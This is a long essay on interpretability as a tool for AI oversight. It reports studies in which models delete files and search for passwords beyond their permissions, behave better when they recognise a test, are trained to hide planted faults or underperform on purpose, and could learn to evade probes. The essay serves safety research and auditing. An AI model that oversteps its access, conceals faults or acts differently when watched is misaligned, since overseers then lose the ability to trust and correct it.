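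"Lemon juice prevents scurvy" was true and, like Snow's explanation, useful until circumstances changed in a way it did not cover. In this case, the Navy switched from lemons to limes. The switch was so harmful because the acid theory suggested that limes would work too. If the Navy had admitted that it didn't know why lemons worked, it would have had a reason to test limes on a long voyage first.

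### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model. Earlier safeguards against misuse usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy based on a data explanation: a model learns about biological threats from text in its training data, so a model trained without that text should lack the knowledge.

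They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The strict version discarded all of these. In a milder version, a small classifier re-examined the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

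Ignorance was hard to measure because the standard test offers four answers to each question, and someone who always picks the longest gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

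The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of scientific text about biothreats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models.

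These results did not require knowing which components store knowledge about viruses, or when those components form. But the explanation covers only what a model remembers. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, and a search tool would routinely supply such passages. As with lime juice, the explanation was no longer enough once circumstances changed, but here the researchers looked for the change and tested it before anyone relied on the filter. Someone with a search tool could also read the passages without the model's help, so the harm the model adds may be limited.

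Circuit breaking covers part of the gap because it disrupts the processing of harmful material regardless of its source. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the passage. No combination of safeguards held up when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage. Filtering acts on data and circuit breaking on activations, and they complement each other although nobody has linked them in a single explanation. Having one would not have changed the decision to filter. Deciding whether to attach a search tool did require more than the data explanation, and a test with 1,000 questions provided the answer.

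Another experiment in the same study is a reason not to rely too heavily on the data explanation, that a model knows what it has read. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that giving a model false beliefs should work even better than keeping it ignorant, so they had another model rewrite the biothreat papers with errors and trained on the result. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, which the data explanation did not predict. They suspect that text resembling biology prepared the models to exploit shortcuts in the test.

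### A feature that gave early warning

Kowal and colleagues used a direction in a model's activations to find the training examples behind emergent misalignment. OpenAI had already looked for the internal parts that carry it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice about health, cars, money and other subjects. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers searched for the cause in four steps:

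1. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates whose activation had increased.
3. They strengthened each candidate in the original model, and picked ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the model coherent. Weakening these ten in the misaligned models made them behave better.
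4. They read the texts that activate the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, which also brings out their other habits.

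The most useful result for an overseer came from datasets that mixed good and bad examples. The tests first detected misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice examples were bad, or 75 per cent of the code examples. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the test score was still zero. A developer watching this feature could have stopped to examine the dataset before the tests detected any misalignment.

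The repair, however, did not use the feature. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model further on secure code, and after about 120 examples its misalignment had almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code. Anyone who had seen the misbehaviour could have tried this without knowing about personas.

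Strengthening a single feature never reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues think that explaining how the features work together may require circuits. They also say their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could provoke it readily, and were comparing a model with itself before and after a short course of training. When they ranked the features without using the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But they don't know how they would have confirmed which features mattered without a test for the behaviour.

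*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later applied the same approach to other models and reports that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play grew stronger in every model, while features for refusal and empathetic language weakened. However, most of the features that changed the most had nothing to do with alignment, so a developer who read down the list would spend most of her time on irrelevant ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona from a model before it is fine-tuned to misbehave, and shows by intervention that the persona can produce the misalignment. If that holds generally, a developer could set up the alarm before fine-tuning begins, without first producing a misaligned model.

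In this case, whether a developer needs to combine the explanations depends on what she is deciding. The feature is enough to decide whether to pause. But it doesn't identify which of the 6,000 examples are bad, so if she wants to clean the dataset instead of diluting it, she also needs a data explanation, such as the one from Kowal and colleagues.

### When a model recognises that it is being tested

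Wang and colleagues could at least trust their test to find misbehaviour once there was enough of it. Testers have a different problem if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, includes 100 invented situations in which the model could gain by doing something unethical, such as deleting evidence while nobody is keeping logs. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80 per cent it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

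The researchers wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on this recognition. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, a prompt described the assistant as undergoing a test and its partner described an ordinary conversation, and the researchers subtracted the activations on one from those on the other. To suppress a direction $v$, they changed the activations $h$ at every token to

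$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model produces nonsense. They repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Answers that mention a test, before | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
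| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, the unmodified model refused to delete files that would have exposed its own misconduct. When researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with being tested, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unmodified model's answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't say so.

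### What else did the suppression change?

The experiment doesn't establish 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misalignment, though the figure is often quoted that way. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect without visible damage, and a slightly damaged model may reason less well about right and wrong. In the case of the deleted files, the model never discussed the deletion, which is unusual when a Claude model misbehaves without interference. Anthropic thinks the change may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

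The directions may also represent more than recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to encode ethics, because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features concern good or bad conduct. But one of the features is labeled "Rationalism and AI safety", and weakening the "Fake or suspicious content" feature might make a model less suspicious of everything, including a colleague's request to falsify accounts.

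To test whether any disturbance would cause misconduct, the researchers suppressed ten random features, and none produced a misaligned action. This is good evidence against that possibility, but it is a better control for the ten targeted features than for the four directions from prompts, which the researchers did not scale to the same size.

The figure of 8 to 9 per cent may also be partly due to chance, because it is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0 and 5 per cent. If every direction had a true rate of 4 per cent and the results were independent, the highest of 14 would be about 7 or 8 per cent by chance alone.

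The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that some of the model's good behaviour on some tests depends on activations related to recognising those tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, had reached a similar position from the model's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that low rates of deception were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

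Anthropic released the model and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy yet. It based this partly on a comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the invented scenarios meant to tempt it, without any interference. It also drew on the history of training. When the researchers ran the same experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, its conduct got much worse, in some cases worse than Sonnet 4's. The final version must therefore have improved in some way that doesn't depend on recognising tests. This second kind of explanation made the conclusion more favourable.

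Anthropic does not know the mechanism. Recognising a test might remind the model of its principles, or the model might be behaving well to look good to the examiner. An overseer would treat these two cases very differently, but she needs a more complete component explanation to tell them apart. Tracing the recognition to particular training documents might help Anthropic train the next model differently, but it probably would not have changed the decision about this one.

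Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives this audit as an example of why his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for near-complete understanding, since subtracting the activations on a single pair of prompts had been enough. This showed that a score of zero needed further checking, but it didn't make the tests reliable again, because nobody knows how the altered model differs from the one customers use.

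### How later audits handled the same problem

Anthropic improved the experiment for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 by replacing the random features with directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, so that the controls were built in the same way as the directions under test. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, mainly going along with harmful instructions, and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The altered model still behaved better than its unaltered predecessors.

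The researchers also estimated how often the model recognises tests. They trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and found signs of test recognition in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in automated audits, mostly without any mention in the answer. They found the same signs in seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own everyday use. The comparison matters because mistaking real work for a test would be a different problem.

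Models have since come to recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an automated investigator with access to the model's internals judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

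cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. A figure of 43 per cent sounds alarming, but if the choice in most of those conversations was to point out that the scenario looked artificial and then behave as usual, it has little bearing on release. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, with all its faults, gave an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a reader of the newer figure needs one too.

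### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, unlike in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the organisers know the right answer because they train a model to have a hidden fault. People who don't know what the fault is then try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored and to conceal this aim, and three of four teams discovered the aim. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts could not identify models that underperformed on purpose.

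One failure among four teams is too little evidence to show which tools or kind of access made the difference, and nobody can repeat a game with people who have learned the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted each of 14 faults in four versions of a model, for 56 models in total. The faults included flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and hostility to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses.

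| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model to write many openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Strengthening "honesty" in the activations | 22.3% |

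The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use internals helped on some models, especially those that had learned their fault from documents describing it. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most robustly not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Strengthening "honesty" made the agent worse on all the models, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

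Some of the best tools seem to work by eliciting content from the training data. In one case, the model's fault was that it gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No tool based on the model's internals revealed this. But when the agent made the model write the user's part of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples were full of such users. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different laboratories, and it found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the more easily audited versions. An auditor can therefore learn something about how the training data explains a fault without having access to the data.

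Models' internals sometimes gave equally good hints, but the agent did not always use them. One model wrote programs that only returned the answers its tests expected. Its active features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent did better with a model that was hostile to regulation. On one version of that model, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 once it could see features related to AI governance, which led it to ask about policy.

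A run counted as a success if any one of the ten guesses was right, whether or not the agent had confirmed it. But in the cases of the feedback to Anthropic and the hostility to regulation, the agent followed up the hint by talking to the model until the fault showed, and that evidence would already give a company reason to withhold the model. The harder part was thinking of the right suspicion, and any kind of explanation could help with that. A developer can also read the training data, which the agent could not. Half of these models learned their fault from conversations that demonstrate it, so reading a few pages would probably have revealed it. Reading the data wouldn't help much with faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted faults may be easier to find because the training that produces them is so narrow.

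### Reckless actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had a fault that nobody had planted. While working on software, the model sometimes deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete or searched for passwords it had no permission to use. Anthropic investigated using explanations based on components, training and data, and each was useful for something different.

The component explanation was the most detailed. Features related to risky code and security were active while the model did these things, which indicates that it represented the actions as unsafe. Anthropic reported the same of its successor, Mythos 5. Strengthening directions for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while strengthening frustration or caution had the opposite effect. In the password case, both weakening and strengthening the "unsafe and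 risky code" feature stopped the search. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened and refused when it was strengthened. In other cases, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common, and only a large one suppressed it. A developer who knew only that the feature was active during bad behaviour could easily have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

To test the training explanation, the researchers cut conversations off just before the misconduct and had versions of the model from before and after its final stage of training continue them. The later version cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked more often. It took destructive actions slightly less often, so the final stage of training was not their main source.

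The researchers then tried to use the features to explain the changes and mostly failed, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases they succeeded by searching the training data for distinctive phrases or commands from the misconduct and finding examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour. They concluded that those examples explained some of the misconduct better than any general mechanism inside the model did.

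This is the clearest case in which one kind of explanation would have led to the wrong repair, or to none, and another kind suggested a better one. Someone who studied only the features would have kept adjusting them. The researchers made progress by turning to the data when studying the features stopped helping, and they didn't need to link the two to do so.

Anthropic also used internal features to monitor training as it happened. It sampled conversations from the training run, picked out those in which a feature for deception, unsafe behaviour or something similar was unusually active, and had people review the worst. In one, the model had been told to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. As it did so, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The model's solution was valid, but rewarding it might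 have taught the model to get round restrictions in general. Reviewers couldn't have learned from the feature alone that the cause was a missing tool, but it was enough to help them find this conversation among far more than they could read.

By September 2026, Anthropic had, for a different reason, raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change, which it had already discussed in an August risk report, to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

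## Can partial explanations show that a hidden fault is absent?

Partial explanations have helped developers find faults and choose repairs. Before releasing a model, however, a company also has to judge whether any dangerous fault remains that nobody has found. The best argument for unifying explanations starts from this kind of judgement:

1. Trustworthy oversight must rule out hidden faults.
2. Only a complete explanation of a model can rule them out.
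3. A complete explanation must unify component, data and training explanations.

If all three premises are true, partial explanations can never be enough for trustworthy oversight, however useful they are along the way.

### Which decisions require proof of absence?

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for ruling out faults in AI models. He observed that businesses don't use AI for many safety-critical tasks because nobody can set firm limits on what an opaque system will do. He hoped that looking inside models would let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions.

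Other safety-critical industries set a limit on the risk of failure rather than proving that failure is impossible. Aviation regulators, for example, accept an airliner's systems if engineers can show that a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A much looser limit is enough for many decisions about AI.

Ordinary testing can supply one. Suppose that a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 independent test conversations all miss it is

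$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A company that runs these tests and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That may be good enough if the fault is an occasional clumsy answer. But if the fault is repeating passwords and the assistant has a million conversations a day, the same result is consistent with almost 1,000 leaks a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

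The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. They are not if the fault appears only after a secret trigger, or only when the model does not recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic feared with Sonnet 4.5. More testing of the same kind won't bound the risk from such faults, so an overseer has a good reason to look inside the model, though she may still need only a bound on that risk.

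How low the bound must be depends on how bad a single failure would be and whether anyone could stop a second one. A company can withdraw an assistant that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be free to deploy models that meet rigorously defined thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. Waiting for full understanding would delay useful applications and feedback from real use. They recommend ambitious interpretability for a team whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour.

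Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee a hidden fault is absent. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared this to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. Employers can't get that guarantee either, so they limit what one employee can do alone.

### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever completely explain a large model, and whether trying is a good use of their time. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two main reasons to try. First, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may behave just like one that does share them, so people need to look inside to tell the two apart. Second, future models will differ from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give warning before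 it fails, if people know why it works.

Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained how a small language model, GPT-2 small, picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did this in models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests available, and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

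Large language models have many billions of weights, and even much smaller networks are hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC thinks researchers will probably have to find it easy to explain networks with a few hundred weights before they can fully explain a large language model.

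Since giving up on complete explanations, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has tested its work on measurable problems in current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. These proxy tasks include auditing games. Nanda no longer expects to understand a model so well that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he equally doubts that any other current research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems.

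Nanda does expect lower risk. His team studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and found that they could detect harmful requests even when a jailbreak had got the model to comply. Probes need so little compute that they can run on every conversation. But few people had tried to attack them yet, so Nanda could not say how well they would hold up in real use.

One reader who replied to Gao questioned the goal of full understanding. No person can hold every detail of a large model in mind, so perhaps the goal is for a researcher to be able to answer any single question about the model, given enough time. But to answer even one question perfectly, she would have to show that no hidden structure in the model makes her answer wrong. If she wants to know whether the model ever reveals a password, any part she has not explained might cause it to. If she accepts an answer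 that is very probably right, it is unclear how her work differs from pragmatic interpretability. The reader still wants most of the research Gao describes to continue.

Another reader defended ambitious work, arguing that a partial method loses value as people rely on it. If developers train a model not to trigger a probe, the model may behave as before, with the signal hidden from the probe. Someone who understood what produced the signal could correct the cause instead.

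Other critics complain that Nanda's team has given up on basic science. They argue that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use mechanics or evolution, and that researchers who insist on a foreseeable benefit within ten years might never start such projects. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. It recommends checking after a few weeks whether a line of work is leading anywhere. The critics may be right about how great discoveries happen, but an overseer who must approve or reject a model this month has to rely on what is already known.

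### Do short explanations leave out the dangerous cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. They regard AI models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing individual molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, nobody would need such a large model. A short explanation therefore leaves out the cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

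Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of texts. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

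That verdict, from May 2025, looks too harsh now that researchers have used internal features to get early warning of misalignment and to question a model's perfect test results. The point about rare cases is still a strong objection to claims that a fault is absent, but it also applies to representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead. In that approach, researchers read and change broad patterns of activation without tracing circuits. A pattern that accompanies dishonesty in most conversations may be missing from a rare but important one. Their argument about length is weaker, because an explanation can be far longer than a paragraph if a computer can check it.

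### What a search of 30 per cent can establish

Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a partial search can mislead. A team announces that it found no deception circuit, but it examined only 30 per cent of the model's computations. The other 70 per cent could still contain one.

We can work out how much the search should reassure the team under some generous assumptions. Suppose that the team initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the model had a deception circuit, that the circuit could equally well be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. After searching a share $c$ of the model and finding nothing, the chance that the circuit exists is

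$$P = \frac{0.1\,(1 - c)}{0.1\,(1 - c) + 0.9}$$

Searching 30 per cent of the model lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 7.2 per cent. Searching 90 per cent lowers it to 1.1 per cent, and searching 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

A real search would probably provide weaker evidence. Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model's computations an analysis covers. A circuit may also lie partly outside the area covered, so the team sees only a few harmless-looking pieces. If the developers trained the model against the team's tools, the circuit is more likely to be where those tools don't work.

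A team might make the same mistake with features by checking the 1,000 that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finding that none contributes to deception, and concluding that the model has no deceptive mechanism. Features with harmless labels can also contribute to deception, and OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, so 1,000 would be about one in 2,100. A sparse autoencoder also only approximates the model and may reproduce its activations by a different calculation, so a circuit missing from the autoencoder may still exist in the model.

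Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched. For example, a researcher could report finding no deception circuit among the parts and connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. An overseer can then see how much remains unexamined.

### Circuits that suffice and circuits that are complete

Researchers can also miss part of a mechanism they have studied closely. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficient circuit, which reproduces the behaviour by itself on the test examples, may still omit edge cases, redundant pathways and context-dependent variations that a complete circuit would include.

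*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of GPT-2 small that Gao mentions, introduced a test for completeness. Let $F$ measure how well a network performs the task, and let $M$ be the model and $C$ the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing any set of its parts, $K$, should affect the circuit and the model equally. The difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should therefore be small for every $K$. Suppose that a model has two identical routes to the right answer and needs only one. A researcher who finds one route has a sufficient circuit. But when she removes that route, her circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 1, so her circuit is incomplete. To be certain that a circuit is complete, she would have to try every possible $K$, and a circuit with two dozen heads has more than 16 million.

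GPT-2 small has backup attention heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads help produce that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and that deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads take over. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

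Gong and colleagues proved that any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model can give a dormant backup the same score as an irrelevant head. Neither has any effect while the other parts work, but the backup becomes active when another part fails. An investigator could therefore score every head in the model and still miss a mechanism that produces the fault in other circumstances.

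To fix this, they measure each head's effect twice, with and without the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when those three are removed. This ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

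But the investigator must already know which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives nearly half a million possible sets of three. Someone checking for a deception circuit that may not exist has no known heads to start from.

Standard search methods are likely to leave redundant components out of a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most methods corrupt one component at a time, so they can overlook components that substitute for each other. Activation patching, which restores components in a corrupted run, reveals these but can miss components that work only together. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. Researchers also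 prefer small circuits, which gives them another reason to leave out redundant components.

The same caution applies to simulated nervous systems. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches them for sufficient circuits and generally finds more than one. A circuit is sufficient only for a particular simulator, set of inputs and length of time, and an animal may not need it.

Researchers can still make useful claims of absence if they keep them narrow. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models that handle animacy, roughly the difference between living and non-living things. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched again with the same method and found no strong, compact backup circuit. They add that a backup might be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different objective.

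### Can anyone limit what the unexplained parts do?

An investigator may be able to calculate the largest effect that part of a model could have without knowing what that part does. Suppose a model produces a forbidden word only if the word's score is above 0. Together, the parts she understands always contribute −5 or less, and she can prove from the weights that all the other parts together never contribute more than 3. The score can't exceed −2, so she has shown that the model never produces the word, even though she can explain only some of its parts.

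In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They compared 102 ways of constructing the proof and checked that the proofs carried over to models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Wu and colleagues later used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for networks that learn group operations.

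The main difficulty is that worst-case errors accumulate across layers. If each of ten layers could double the error from the layer before, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10. According to Gross and colleagues, compounding errors that have no structure to exploit are a key obstacle to short proofs. Large language models have many more layers than the networks in these studies.

It is also easier to prove that a model is accurate than to prove that it has no hidden fault. A model proven right on at least 99.9 per cent of inputs could still have a fault in the other 0.1 per cent, and someone who planted a secret trigger would make it rare enough to fall there. To prove that a model never deceives anyone, researchers would also need a mathematical definition of deception, which is much harder to specify than the correct answer when a model has to pick the largest of several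 numbers.

An overseer can prevent some harms without explaining the model. For example, an assistant with no access to a company's files can't delete them, though it may still have a fault that would lead it to do so if it had access.

A partial explanation can therefore sometimes rule out a fault, but for large language models this is so far mostly theoretical. An overseer who can't remove the model's opportunity to do harm has no practical way to rule out a hidden fault with a partial explanation.

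### Does a complete explanation have to be unified?

Even if only a complete explanation could show that a fault is absent, that explanation wouldn't have to mention training data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Once a model's weights are fixed, someone who could predict its response to every input would know whether it ever reveals a password, even if she knew nothing about the documents it had learned from.

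A unified explanation can miss a fault. Imagine an investigator who explains how a model writes database code. She identifies the attention heads responsible, the training documents that shaped them and the checkpoints at which they formed, and she confirms every link by retraining the model. But the model also adds a security hole whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. If she never tried a prompt with that name, her explanation won't reveal the fault, because it is a thorough explanation of a different behaviour.

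The argument for unification has two premises, that ruling out a hidden fault requires a complete explanation and that a complete explanation must be unified. No single meaning of "complete" makes both true. If a complete explanation has to include the origins of every mechanism, it must draw on data and training, but an overseer doesn't need to know those origins to establish that the finished model lacks a fault. If it has to cover only the model's computations, she may well need one, but it doesn't have to be unified.

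The investigator might still find a clue in the training data, such as a batch of documents that pair the company's name with insecure code. She could then try the name in a prompt without first linking the documents to any attention head.

### What survives of the argument

The argument does show that some decisions require much better coverage of a model than anyone now has. If a single failure would be disastrous and irreversible, an overseer shouldn't approve the model because a team searched part of it and found nothing, or because a circuit reproduced its behaviour on the test cases. Tracing that circuit to its training documents would still leave the rest of the model unexamined. The overseer would learn more by asking what the team didn't examine, which backup mechanisms its method could have missed, and how much the unexplained parts could change the result.

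For large models, researchers cannot yet answer those questions well enough to prove that a fault is absent. A unified explanation wouldn't provide that proof either, so she has no reason to wait for one. She can refuse to approve the use, or change the decision so it no longer depends on proof, for instance by keeping the weights private, withholding dangerous tools or approving only a trial she can stop.

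## Do several partial explanations add up to stronger evidence?

An overseer who can't prove that a fault is absent may still have several weaker kinds of evidence. Suppose testers sent a model thousands of prompts and saw nothing wrong, researchers searched its features for signs of deception, and somebody read its fine-tuning data. All three searches were incomplete. How much more they should reassure her than any one alone depends mostly on whether they would have missed the same faults.

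### Why agreement between methods counts

Population biologists study systems too complicated to model realistically. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't be sure whether a result reflects nature or the simplification. Levins proposed tackling the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a finding a robust theorem if the different models led to similar results.

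One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that includes simple genetics, which the other two leave out.

His example of a fragile result is that species that multiply faster have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding a term for predators can reverse it:

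$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K} - p x$$

Here $x$ is the population size, $r$ its rate of increase, $K$ the number of animals the environment can support, and $p$ the rate at which predators remove them. The population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$. If $K$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 0.1, a species with an $r$ of 0.2 settles at 500 animals and one with an $r$ of 0.5 settles at 800, so the species that multiplies faster is now more numerous.

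Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to instruments, experiments and arguments. If each step of an argument has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-step argument has only a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout. But if three independent arguments lead to the same conclusion and each has a 40 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 per cent. Wimsatt also wanted scientists to find the conditions under which their methods agree and to explain any disagreements.

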